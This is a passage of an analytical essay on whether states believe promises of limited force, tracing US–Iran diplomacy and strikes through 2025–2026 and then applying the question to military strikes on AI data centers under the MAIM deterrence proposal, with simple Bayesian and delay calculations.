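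About two weeks later the United States proposed peace talks in Pakistan. Iranian officials told the mediators that Trump had tricked them twice and "we don't want to be fooled again", according to Axios' *Iran suspects Trump's peace talk push is another trick*. They pointed to the troop reinforcements then on their way to the region as a sign that the offer was a ruse. In an example of the assurance dilemma, Trump's advisers thought the same reinforcements proved he was serious. One of them described Trump as holding out a hand for a deal while keeping the other in a fist.

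Both governments tried to prove their good faith with more than words. The White House suggested that Vice President JD Vance might join the talks, partly because of his rank and partly because the Iranians did not see him as a hawk. Trump said that Iran had sent a valuable "present" related to oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, and he took it as evidence that he was dealing with people who could deliver. He also postponed strikes on Iranian power plants for five days. All of these steps were easy to reverse. Meanwhile, American and Israeli officials said that another two to three weeks of war were planned even if the talks took place.

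Iran kept bargaining despite its distrust, but it had a clear motive to express that distrust to the mediators, Pakistan, Egypt and Turkey, because they could press Washington for better terms. Its other demands also grew, and by late March it wanted fees from ships passing through the strait, an end to all sanctions, reparations and the closure of American bases in the Persian Gulf. Davenport notes that these demands went beyond what Iran had sought before the war and suggests that its new leaders believed they had leverage.

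Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on April 8. At the end of May Mohammad-Bagher Ghalibaf, Iran's chief negotiator, wrote that Iran did not trust guarantees or words and would act only after the other side had acted. He added, "We seize concessions not through dialogue, but with missiles", according to The Jerusalem Post. Both statements helped him at home, where rivals could call the deal he was negotiating a surrender.

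### A written promise

The two governments announced a 14-paragraph memorandum on June 14. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) quotes its main pledge, in which the United States, Iran and their allies promised "not to initiate any war or military operation against each other". They also agreed to refrain from threats of force. Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed the memorandum on June 17. Negotiators then had 60 days, extendable by agreement, to reach a final nuclear deal. Iran was to reopen the strait, and the United States licensed Iranian oil sales until August 21.

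This was the closest Iran had come to the guarantee it had been asking for since the previous summer, but it had gaps from the start. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, said the memorandum did not bind Israel. Trump threatened to resume attacks if there was no final deal, which appeared to breach the ban on threats. Mojtaba Khamenei, who had succeeded his father as supreme leader, said he had permitted the signing despite having a "different view" of what the text should include.

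The fighting resumed about two weeks later. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two vessels in the strait and retaliated. Negotiators still met in Doha on June 30 and July 1. The United States struck again on July 7 and 8, citing further attacks on merchant ships, and Iran fired missiles and drones at American facilities in Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar and Jordan, according to Xinhua's *伊朗外长：无意延长停火协议 未决定重启谈判* (2026). Trump declared the memorandum finished, and Iran's foreign ministry accused the United States of violating it.

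If Iran did attack the ships, the American strikes of June and July reveal much less about American aims than the February 28 attack does, because a state that wanted only open shipping might well have fired back. Iranian officials have presented the episode differently, and Araghchi now counts it as another time an agreement failed to protect Iran.

Chatham House's *Will the US–Iran ceasefire hold?* (2026), written five days after the signature, had explained the memorandum with little reference to trust. It argued that both governments were buying time. Trump wanted the strait open and oil prices down before the November midterm elections, while Iran needed to repair its economy and assess the damage to its forces. The commentary warned that this might be only a peace between wars, and that the risk of renewed fighting would probably grow if talks ran past the elections and Trump came out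 of them stronger.

### From blockade to stalemate

After two more weeks of daily attacks, the United States turned to a naval blockade to force Iran to reopen the strait fully, Fortune (2026) reported in August. Araghchi had just said that there was no ceasefire left to extend, yet a senior Iranian official was threatening to attack the blockading force unless Washington implemented the June memorandum within weeks. Iran was treating the memorandum as broken to explain its distrust, while still demanding that the United States carry it out.

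By November Iran had set seven conditions for reopening the strait, and US Secretary of State Marco Rubio had rejected them. NDTV Profit's *Iran's Foreign Minister Araghchi Outlines US Deal Terms, Dismisses Any Agreement* reports that Araghchi asked what the point was of an agreement that might be violated two months later, and recalled that fighting had resumed 15 days after the June deal. Asianet Newsable's *Tehran Demands Guarantees Before Any Future Agreements With Washington* reports that he said the June memorandum was "no longer on the table". The distrust was mutual. Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* relays an Al Arabiya report that Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment.

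After his party did badly in the midterms, Trump gave his clearest sign yet that diplomacy might avert another major round of fighting, according to Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*. This is roughly what the Chatham House commentary implied a president weakened by the elections would do. But in early December Trump said that he needed no deal because the blockade was working, and that it would "make sense" for Israel to strike Iran again once it had a new government, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, replied that the strait would stay closed until Iran's conditions were met, with "no exceptions". The Associated Press had also reported that week that Netanyahu came close to ordering new attacks but held off when he could not get American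 support. Netanyahu's office called the report fake. If the report was true, the United States could restrain Israel, which was the part of the guarantee that Iran had doubted most, but Trump's remark gave Iran reason not to rely on this.

### What the breakdown did to belief

According to the past-actions view, Iran stopped believing American promises because it had seen several fail. The table lists four assurances that the United States gave, some only by implication.

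| When | What the United States said or implied | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025, before the strike | Iran had two weeks to make a deal | American bombers struck within days |
| June 22–23, 2025 | The strike was limited to three nuclear sites | No further American attack for eight months |
| February 2026 | Talks would go on the following week | The United States and Israel attacked two days later |
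| June 17, 2026 | The two sides would not start military operations against each other | American strikes resumed within about two weeks, with each side blaming the other |

The United States made only one promise of limited force in this case, on June 22 and 23, 2025, and it kept that promise. The other promises were about whether an attack would come at all. If Iran learned from the record, it learned that American diplomacy did not protect it from attack. It had less evidence that American strikes go further than announced. An official who felt deceived might not separate the two lessons, though, and the attack of February 2026 damaged trust in both American diplomacy and American promises of limited force. It showed that the narrow aims stated in 2025 did not limit what the United States would want eight months later.

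The earlier arithmetic illustrates how much more a broken promise could lower Iran's belief that American aims were limited than a kept one could raise it. Suppose that belief had started at 50 percent, and Iran thought a state with expansive aims would stop 60 percent of the time. The halt of June 2025 would have raised its belief to 60 percent. The attack of February 2026 would then have cut it to about 27 percent, and it would take four more kept promises to get back to 60. If Iran counted the strikes of the following summer as another broken promise, its belief would have dropped to about 9 percent. If it privately accepted that attacks on shipping had provoked them, its belief would have stayed near 27 percent. Iran's real starting point was surely lower than 50 percent, since Trump had abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018.

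Iran's demands changed as this account predicts. In 2025 Araghchi wanted an assurance covering the period of the talks. In March 2026 Iran wanted one that also covered Israel and had no end date. By the end of May Ghalibaf was dismissing guarantees and asking for action first. A government that no longer believes promises should want immediate gains and prefer concessions it can reverse, and the terms Iran accepted in June mostly fit. Iran received permission to sell oil at once, and although it gave up its closure of the strait, it could close the strait again by attacking a few ships.

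### What Iran would have asked for anyway

The current-interests view explains much of the same conduct without assuming any loss of trust. Israel had said openly that it would keep striking Iran to protect its interests, and American forces were still arriving while Trump offered talks. Any government in that position would want a guarantee against attack, whether or not anyone had deceived it. Asking for guarantees was also an established Iranian position before either war. In the Vienna talks of 2021 and 2022, Iranian negotiators wanted an assurance that no later president would leave a restored nuclear agreement, though that demand arose from the American withdrawal in 2018 and so supports the past-actions view too.

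Iran's terms also reflected its leverage. It asked for reparations and the closure of bases after it had shown that it could disrupt oil shipments. In August Araghchi boasted that Iran had refused a ceasefire until it could have one on its own terms, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Tehran pushed for US-Iran war so ceasefire could be on its terms*. He was speaking to Iranian educators and had a war to justify, so he may have overstated how much choice Iran had. Still, distrust of American promises alone would have given Iran no particular reason to demand shipping fees, which are explained by its leverage. Fear explains why it also wanted a guarantee. Because Iran made both demands together, we cannot use public statements to separate the effect of its strength from the effect of its distrust.

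The record may also have made American threats easier to believe. After June 2025 nobody in Tehran could assume that the United States would never bomb Iran, and Vatanka's account suggests that by February officials expected it to. Yet Iran did not give way. *Iran would react 'ferociously' to any US attack, warns of regional conflict* (Walden, 2026) reported that, according to the American negotiator Steve Witkoff, Trump wondered why Iran had not "capitulated" under such pressure. Iranian commentators described American demands as a series that would run from enrichment to missiles to regional allies and end in permanent weakness. If the leadership believed this, giving way on enrichment would only have brought the next demand. Proving that it would use force therefore did the United States little good, because Iran doubted that compliance would spare it.

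A year of bombing may not have strengthened American threats everywhere. Duck of Minerva's *How the Iran War harms U.S. deterrence* (2026) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which former American officials ranked ways of deterring China. Standing firm in disputes averaged 2.9 out of 5, below conventional military capabilities at 3.3. It averaged 2.4 among a group asked about standing firm even if that weakened those capabilities. The war with Iran used up munitions that the United States would need against China. By December Rezaei was calling Trump's talk of needing no deal "posturing", though an Iranian official would probably have said so whatever he thought.

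### Records that could separate the explanations

The most useful Iranian documents would be the minutes of the Supreme National Security Council from July 2025, when Araghchi set his condition for talks; February 2026, when the council had to plan for a limited strike; and June 2026, when it weighed the memorandum. If the past-actions view is right, officials in June 2026 should have given the American pledge less weight because of Geneva and argued for terms that did not depend on it. If the current-interests view is right, they should have discussed carriers, missile stocks, oil prices and the American elections, and mentioned past deceptions mainly in drafts meant for mediators.

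Instructions to the negotiators would be even better evidence, because they would show which demands Iran was ready to drop. If Iran's government had lost faith in American promises, it might have given up a written guarantee early and held out for sanctions relief and control of the strait. It would have made concessions to get a guarantee if it still thought one would restrain Washington somewhat. Insisting on a guarantee in public while trading it away in private would suggest that the demand was mostly a bargaining position.

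The minutes from February might also explain how the attackers were able to kill the supreme leader on the first day, even though Iranian officials had said for weeks that everything was on high alert and that they would treat any strike as the start of a full war. Perhaps Israeli intelligence was simply too good. But if the council's papers show that Khamenei's guards had relaxed because another round of talks was due the following week, then Iran's leaders trusted American diplomacy more that February than their public statements suggested.

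## What a strike on AI infrastructure achieves, and why the striker might return

After losing data centers to a limited strike, a state has to work out what its attacker still wants. The attacker returns if r × V > c, meaning that destroying what remains is worth more to it than another round would cost. For AI infrastructure, which includes the data centers, chips and power supply behind advanced AI systems, that depends on the attacker's motive and on how fast the owner can replace what was destroyed.

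### The threat that MAIM describes

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They fear that one state will try to dominate the others by being the first to build superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If that state succeeded, its rivals would be at its mercy, and if it lost control of the AI, everyone might suffer. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it is complete, and a state that expects this has reason not to start. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes relations between the leading AI powers, and they want governments to make the arrangement more stable.

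The threatened responses form a ladder. The first step is espionage to find out what the rival is doing, followed by covert interference with training runs, the long computations in which a model learns. Next come open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives two reasons for having a ladder. The target gets a chance to back down between steps, and an attacker unsure of what will work can try milder measures first.

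A state that launches missiles under this scheme is promising to leave its rival alone as long as the rival doesn't resume a project of the kind that provoked the strike. An unconditional promise never to strike again would reassure the rival more, but it would remove the threat meant to keep the rival from resuming such work. So even if the attacker is sincere when it says it has finished, the rival should take that to mean it has finished for now.

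### What Stokes wrote and what he said

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, discussed such options against China in *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. The report is about how competition between the United States and China would change if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide variety of tasks at a human level, were imminent or already here. Press accounts mixed what Stokes wrote with what he said when he presented the report.

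In the report, as quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes considers sabotage by infiltrators or hackers and suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls missiles and bombs "the final option", the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* also quotes him saying that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". These passages describe what a government could do, though TechRadar's headline presents them as advice. The report makes nine recommendations, none of which is a strike. One is to rehearse, in a scenario exercise, when and how Washington might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI. Another is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

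At an online event, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what they would have to know about China's progress before such actions could be justified. Azernews also attributes this advice to the report. The advice stops short of calling for a strike, but a government would have little need for the answer unless it thought it might strike.

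The report also bears on V, the value of destroying the whole target. It argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because the state would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, which might prove unworkable. A president who believed this would see only a little to gain from delaying China, while one who believed that the first state to build superintelligence would rule the rest would see an almost unlimited gain and find it much harder to stop after one strike.

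A target has to guess which of these the attacker believes, and public debate influences that guess. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, stressed how close CNAS is to official Washington and warned that its ideas could become policy. The newspaper had propaganda reasons to say so. But if American missiles did hit a Chinese data center, officials in Beijing would probably remember that American analysts had discussed such a strike in advance as a way to stop China altogether, and that would make a narrow stated objective harder to believe.

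### Where the line would be

The promise is useful to the target only if the target can tell what would bring another strike. MIRI argues that MAIM lacks a red line that is clear, that other states can monitor, and that a state must cross to get the dangerous capability. In a post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expected this research to take months to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it.

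MIRI's team replies that the process might move too fast, and that a line drawn there leaves almost no margin for error. Progress toward it also comes in small steps, none of which looks like a reason for war. A model trained to write better software is also better at AI research, whether or not its developers wanted that. They cannot predict how good it will be, and they can improve it considerably after training. Foreign spies know less than the developers do. Under the proposal, the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, but MIRI's team finds this circular because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

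The forecaster Peter Wildeford made a related objection by comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a lead in AI builds up gradually and partly out of sight. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics that deterrence can work without perfectly clear lines or perfect monitoring. They have a point about the first decision. A government may hold back from a project because it might lose a huge investment, even if it can't say exactly when an attack would come, and MIRI accepts that this risk could deter a cautious leadership.

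A vague red line does more harm after a strike, because the target has to decide what it can safely rebuild and the attacker can later decide that any new data center crosses the line. A target that really had given up its dangerous project would struggle to prove it, since the same buildings can run a bank's website or train a model. MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chip-making or at the concentration of chips in large data centers, which other countries could monitor more easily. But the target would then have to give up far more in exchange for safety from attack, including many harmless uses of AI.

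### The attacks of 2026

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel opened their second campaign against Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates. *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, calls this the first deliberate attack on a large data center in a war. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was also damaged, though the article notes that it is unclear whether Iran meant to hit it.

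In September Russia began a campaign against data centers in Ukraine. An attack in Kyiv on September 23 cut internet access for about 100,000 households, and others followed within days. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that a strike on September 26 interrupted broadcasts by several television channels. Russia's defense ministry says the Ukrainian armed forces use these centers for communications and intelligence, and it called the strikes a "digital detox".

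Ukraine responded with drone strikes on three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, between October 8 and 11. On October 14 its drones hit a data center that the state-owned bank Sberbank was building in Balakovo, and on October 18 they hit one that serves the social network VKontakte. President Zelensky did not explicitly claim the first attack, but The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* quotes him as saying that Ukraine responds "in mirror-like fashion".

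Russia kept striking Ukrainian data centers. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), a Russian state agency's tally of ministry claims, lists five centers in October, one of which Russia said it had struck twice. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) reports another attack on the night of December 2, on a center in Dnipro.

The Kyiv Independent's November 10 article *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* lists no Ukrainian attack on a Russian data center after October 18. Even if there was a pause, it would be weak evidence of restraint, because Ukraine had announced no limit, the war went on, and its commanders may have sent the drones to refineries instead. Iran's conduct is no more informative. In October its security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be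 targets if fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations commentary *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. All these attacks came during wars already under way, so none is an example of a state that hit such a site, declared itself finished and stopped.

### What a strike removes

The attacks are much better evidence of physical damage. Data centers are large, fixed and hard to hide, and a drone carrying a small explosive charge can do lasting harm. The attack on Amazon's sites disrupted their power supply, and the fire suppression systems added water damage. The table lists what the owners lost and what they kept.

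| Target | Date | What the owner lost | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE and Bahrain | March 1 | Two sites mostly offline six months later, and data stored only there | Most customers resumed work elsewhere from backups or copies |
| Datagroup, Kyiv | September 25 and October 18–19 | Its Kyiv center, beyond repair after the October attack | Services, which ran from backup sites |
| Yandex, three sites | October 8–11 | Several modules, perhaps its main AI chips, and 3 percent of affected cloud data | Most services within about a month |
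| Sberbank, Balakovo | October 14 | Work on a center due to open in 2027 | The bank's existing services |

The Datagroup case shows an attacker returning after a first strike left the service running. Russia damaged a Datagroup center in September, but the company kept operating from its backups. According to the Indian broadcaster Aaj Tak, a ballistic missile attack destroyed the company's Kyiv center in October, and its services still continued. If Russia's aim was to cut them off, the October attack gave it a motive to look for the backup sites.

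Yandex also moved work to undamaged buildings by the end of the first day, although customers' ability to create new cloud resources remained limited, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*. But Yandex had rehearsed losing only one data center, and it lost three in four days. Ukraine had protected itself better by keeping critical data on servers in allied European countries, whereas Russian law requires data to stay in Russia.

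The things an AI developer most needs to survive a strike are probably the easiest to copy. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about two terabytes if each parameter takes two bytes, and that fits on an ordinary portable drive. MIRI makes the same point about sabotage of a training run, after which the developers restart from the last good copy. The staff and their methods will usually survive too, unless the attacker sets out to kill people. So will chips in other buildings, which the government can take over. On November 2 Putin ordered private data centers to reserve 10 percent of their capacity for state use, available within 24 hours.

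Chips are the hardest part of a data center to replace for a state under export controls. Yandex's three supercomputers, two of them at the first site Ukraine hit, run on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily buy. Yandex could not say at first whether the equipment could be recovered. By contrast, the American company xAI said it built its first Memphis data center, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days in 2024, using an existing factory building.

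### How much time a strike buys

Estimates of the Russian delay vary. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) cites the newspaper Kommersant's report that full repairs could take up to six months. Most experts in ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press report, expected months, if not years. Nobody has published a comparable figure for a frontier AI developer, but a simple calculation shows what it would depend on.

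Suppose that an AI project needs another six months' work from all its chips. A strike destroys 80 percent of them, the saved models survive, and the owner takes nine months to install replacements, which all start work together. In those nine months the remaining fifth does 1.8 months' worth of work. The other 4.2 months' worth follows at full speed, so the project ends 13.2 months after the strike, 7.2 months late. As long as the project is still unfinished when the new chips arrive,

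delay = share of chips destroyed × time to replace them

which here is 0.8 × 9. If the replacements arrive steadily over the nine months, the delay is half as long. If the strike also destroyed every saved copy, the project would lose all the time it had already spent as well.

The October strikes hit about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity. If repairs took six months, Russia would lose the equivalent of about 20 days of nationwide computing. This national figure badly understates the harm to its AI developers. If Yandex lost two of its three supercomputers and needed two years to find equivalent chips, its model training would fall 16 months behind.

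The calculation also supports MIRI's claim that sabotage delays a project without preventing it. An attacker who struck again each time the rival finished rebuilding would add another 7.2 months of delay with each strike. But the surviving fifth of the chips would finish the work on their own within 30 months. To stop the project for good, the attacker would have to find and destroy those chips and all later replacements. MIRI's essay reports that in tabletop exercises, where players act out a crisis, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides but had not halted either, though the essay cautions that the sample is small. MAIM's proponents can answer that the attacker may escalate and threaten targets outside AI. MIRI points out that such a threat works by punishment and is more likely to lead to a wider war.

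### When the reason comes back

Suppose each month of delay is worth 10 units to the attacker and a strike costs it 25. The first strike gains 72. Destroying the remaining fifth of the chips would gain only 18, so the attacker has no reason to go on, and its rival can believe the promise to stop without trusting the attacker. Nine months later the new chips are running, and a strike like the first would again gain 72, almost three times its cost.

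If the attacker values each month twice as highly, destroying the last fifth is worth 36, and the attacker has a reason to continue on the first day. If the rival can replace its chips within three months, and a month is still worth 10, the original strike gains only 24 and isn't worth launching. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND essay, recommends making the AI industry more resilient to disruption in order to deter conflict. The second case supports that policy. Spare chips and backup sites could make a promise to stop more believable than any wording would.

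The strike itself gives the target evidence about these numbers. A state that attacks a great power's data centers accepts the risk of a major war, so it must think the delay is worth that risk. Unless the attack hurt it more than it expected, the same comparison will favor another strike once the rival has rebuilt. Retaliation could change the comparison by raising c, but it would bring the war that the target was trying to avoid.

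The value of a strike also depends on the attacker's position in the race. A state close behind the leader might use a seven-month delay to catch up, and would then fear the leader's project less. A state far behind would gain little unless it kept attacking. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack an American project, because it cannot otherwise compete. Estimates of Russia's lag range from Sberbank's six to nine months to the three to five years that CFR cites from a Kremlin-aligned university. If the lag is three to five years, a single strike would make little sense. Delaney also separates the claim that states will sabotage one another's projects from the claim that they should. If the first is true, the target should expect further strikes even from a government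 that has never endorsed MAIM.

Rebuilding in a safer form takes longer and tempts the attacker to strike again before the defenses are finished. After the October strikes, Russia's digital ministry proposed that companies put data centers underground, camouflage them from the air and equip them with drone defenses, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*. Ukraine is moving its own digital infrastructure underground. Some Russian companies have started moving their services abroad, particularly to Kazakhstan, where an attacker would have to bomb a neutral country to reach them. These measures raise c, but they take time, so the promise is weakest when the new chips are running and the defenses are unfinished.

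An attacker may not want everyone to believe its promise of limited force. In the Gulf, fear of another attack has had some of the same effect as bombing. MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a reposted Wall Street Journal report from September, says that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at a planned five-gigawatt complex in the Emirates. The Emirati government is reportedly reviewing the project, which Iran has explicitly threatened. A state that wants to slow a rival's AI program gains when investors and insurers expect it to strike again. But it also needs the rival's government to believe that the attack is over and so not retaliate, and both audiences hear the same announcement.

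## What an earlier record would tell a state whose data centers were hit

The attacker in the data center case once bombed its rival's military sites and then stopped, and it now promises to stop again. On the past-actions view, that earlier restraint gives the rival a reason to hold fire. On the current-interests view, the rival should instead ask what the attacker would gain by striking again, and the AI race could make that gain very large.

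Researchers have mostly asked how to prevent the first attack on an AI project. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the first, each side does best by sabotaging the other, although both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* weighs the advantage each side expects from finishing first against dangers such as losing control of the technology. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests that the two governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but thinks they trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

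No published wargame or survey seems to have tested what a state would believe after an attack on its data centers. The argument here therefore mostly extends research on other disputes, and the numbers are illustrative.

### When the earlier stop should count

The closest experiment is by Cebul and colleagues. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. If Washington refused, China would harass American forces in the East China Sea. Every respondent read that China had settled a similar dispute with Vietnam five years earlier by agreeing to divide the Paracel Islands. Some read that China had kept to the deal, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more.

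Respondents were more willing to believe China's promise to the United States if China had kept its deal with Vietnam. A single kept deal was enough, even though it was with a different country. But both disputes were about islands, so the experiment does not show whether restraint over islands makes a promise about something else more believable. China also promised to make no further demands if the United States gave in, whereas a state whose data centers have been hit has not been offered a bargain.

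If the past-actions view is right, the best precedent for a strike on data centers would be an earlier strike on something the attacker feared as much, such as another country's data centers or a nuclear program. The record also counts for more if the same leader is in charge, if that leader could easily have kept attacking last time, and if the attacker expects to need others to believe its promises in the future.

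Even a good record of restraint may change opinions slowly. In a paper collected in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller warns that foreign audiences can nearly always find words or actions that fit their existing suspicions. He adds that a state that holds back in the AI race will not necessarily change its rivals' impressions much. A state that has just bombed its rival should expect even less credit for holding back.

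### An aim that one strike cannot satisfy

A government that bombs a great power's data centers has to justify the risk to its voters and allies, and the obvious justification is that the rival's AI threatens the nation's survival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang already use such language in their proposal for MAIM. In a passage that Mazarr quotes, they write that a rival with vastly more powerful AI would be "a severe national security emergency". A target that takes this literally will conclude that the attacker puts an almost unlimited value on stopping its AI program and so has reason to return as long as any important chips survive, which makes a promise to stop hard to believe.

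Israel used similar language about nuclear weapons in enemy hands and still did not bomb Iraq's nuclear program again after Osirak. But Iraq had a single large reactor and hid what it built next, while a modern AI industry has many sites that are hard to hide. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A strike on a few buildings would therefore leave most of either country's program standing, which could mean either that the attacker's aim was narrow or that its campaign had barely begun.

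The target needs to know whether the attacker objects to one project or to the whole program. In Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage distinguishes a pre-emptive strike from a threat of force against a state that has broken well-defined safety and security standards. If the attacker had announced years earlier that no state should let AI carry out dangerous research without human oversight, and then struck a laboratory that was doing so, the target would know what to stop. But if the attacker objects that the target was about to win the race, the target would have to lose the race to satisfy it.

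Cebul and colleagues quote Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers, telling UN weapons inspectors in the 1990s that Iraq had no guarantee against another attack whether it complied or not, "because the motivations are political". Aziz had an interest in excusing Iraq's poor compliance, but a target that did believe this would have no reason to give anything up.

### Carrying the record over

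Bayes' rule gave a belief of 60 percent that the attacker had limited aims after one ordinary stop, starting from 50 percent. To predict what the attacker will do now, the target also needs to know how often each kind of state would stop in the present case. Suppose that a limited-aims state would stop after striking data centers only half the time, because the rival rebuilds and the original reason returns, and that an expansive state would stop 10 percent of the time. The chance that the attacker stops is then

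0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

or 34 percent. For an attacker with no record it is 30 percent. The table compares these figures with an ordinary dispute, in which a limited-aims state would stop 90 percent of the time and an expansive one 60 percent. The "telling" stop is one that an expansive state would have made only 20 percent of the time.

| Attacker's record | Belief that its aims are limited | Chance it stops, AI stakes | Chance it stops, ordinary stakes |
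|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 percent | 30 percent | 75 percent |
| One ordinary stop | 60 percent | 34 percent | 78 percent |
| Two ordinary stops | 69 percent | 38 percent | 81 percent |
| One telling stop | 82 percent | 43 percent | 85 percent |
| Aims known to be limited | 100 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |

The record raises the estimate by a similar amount in both columns. One telling stop adds 13 points when the stakes are those of the AI race and 10 when they are ordinary, but the estimate starts much lower in the AI case. A target that needs 80 percent confidence before it holds its fire would reach that level in an ordinary dispute after two ordinary stops or one telling one. In the AI case no record would be enough, because even a state known to have limited aims would strike again half the time.

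Cebul and colleagues point out in a footnote that a reputation for restraint can remove doubt about what kind of state the target faces, but that two states may fight even without that doubt if both know that one of them will later have reason to break their agreement.

The most important figure here is the 50 percent chance that a limited-aims state stops, and it is a guess. If export controls kept the target from replacing its chips for many years, such a state might stop 80 percent of the time. The chance that the attacker stops would then be 45 percent with no record and 67 percent after one telling stop. Even at 50 percent, a record could matter if the target feared a needless war more than a second strike. If retaliating needlessly were one and a half times as harmful as being caught unready, the target could hold back once it was 40 percent confident that the attacker would stop. One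 telling stop would give it that confidence, and two ordinary ones would fall just short.

These figures depend on the doubtful assumption that a state with limited aims in one dispute has limited aims in the next. A government may care much more about AI than it did about a few airfields. If there is an even chance that its aims in the two disputes are unrelated, the belief that its aims are limited falls from 82 percent to 66 percent and the chance that it stops falls from 43 percent to 36 percent, which halves the benefit of a very good record.

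A state might attack AI sites for reasons unrelated to AI. Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan, the United States or China might hit the other's AI industry to pressure its government or weaken its economy. The second column would then be the better guide, because the attacker's interest in the data centers would probably end with the war. The target could learn more from a record of short, limited campaigns in that case than after a strike meant to stop a rival's superintelligence.

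### Whether the earlier stop was a stop

The attacker may describe its earlier operation as proof of restraint, while the target remembers it as the first of two attacks. Pakistan interpreted India's operations in roughly this way, and Iran had even more reason to do so in February 2026. If the target counts the strike on its data centers as a resumption of attacks after a stop, its belief that the attacker's aims are limited falls from 60 percent to 27 percent, using the earlier figures. The chance that the attacker stops this time is then 21 percent, lower than if it had never attacked before.

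Earlier restraint toward a different country avoids this problem, because the new strike does not undo it. This may be the only way in which such a record is better than a record of restraint toward the target itself. Geography and past conflict also matter. Cebul and colleagues cite Sechser's finding that targets are more likely to resist when the state threatening them is nearby, has attacked them before, or can easily send its forces far from home. Sechser attributes this to fear of further demands, but acknowledges that his data cannot prove it.

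The target will also draw conclusions from the choice of weapon. The political scientist Max Abrahms argues that people tend to confuse extreme means with extreme ends, so a government attacked by terrorists assumes they want its destruction even when their demands are modest. He was writing about terrorism, but missile strikes on a country's most valuable computers might have a similar effect. If the fighting widens before it ends, the target may not believe the promise of limited force again. Cebul and colleagues cite the political scientist Thomas Christensen's argument that American troops lost Mao's trust when they crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea in October 1950. After that, Mao dismissed American promises of restraint.

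Days without an attack can rebuild some of the target's belief that the attacker has stopped, but only if a returning attacker would have returned soon. Suppose the target starts out thinking there is a 34 percent chance that the attacker won't return, and that an attacker who plans to return is equally likely to do so on any of the next 30 days. After ten quiet days, its estimate rises to 44 percent, slightly higher than one informative stop in the past would have made it. If the attacker would instead wait nine months for new chips to arrive, ten quiet days are no evidence that it has stopped.

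### If the race is expected to settle everything

An attacker might still keep its word to protect a reputation it will need later. The collateral condition compares the gain from breaking the promise with the value of being believed in future, and the AI race could change both. If a government expects that whichever state builds superintelligence first will dominate the rest for good, it will see little use for a reputation afterward, because it won't need others to believe it if it wins and its promises may not matter if it loses.

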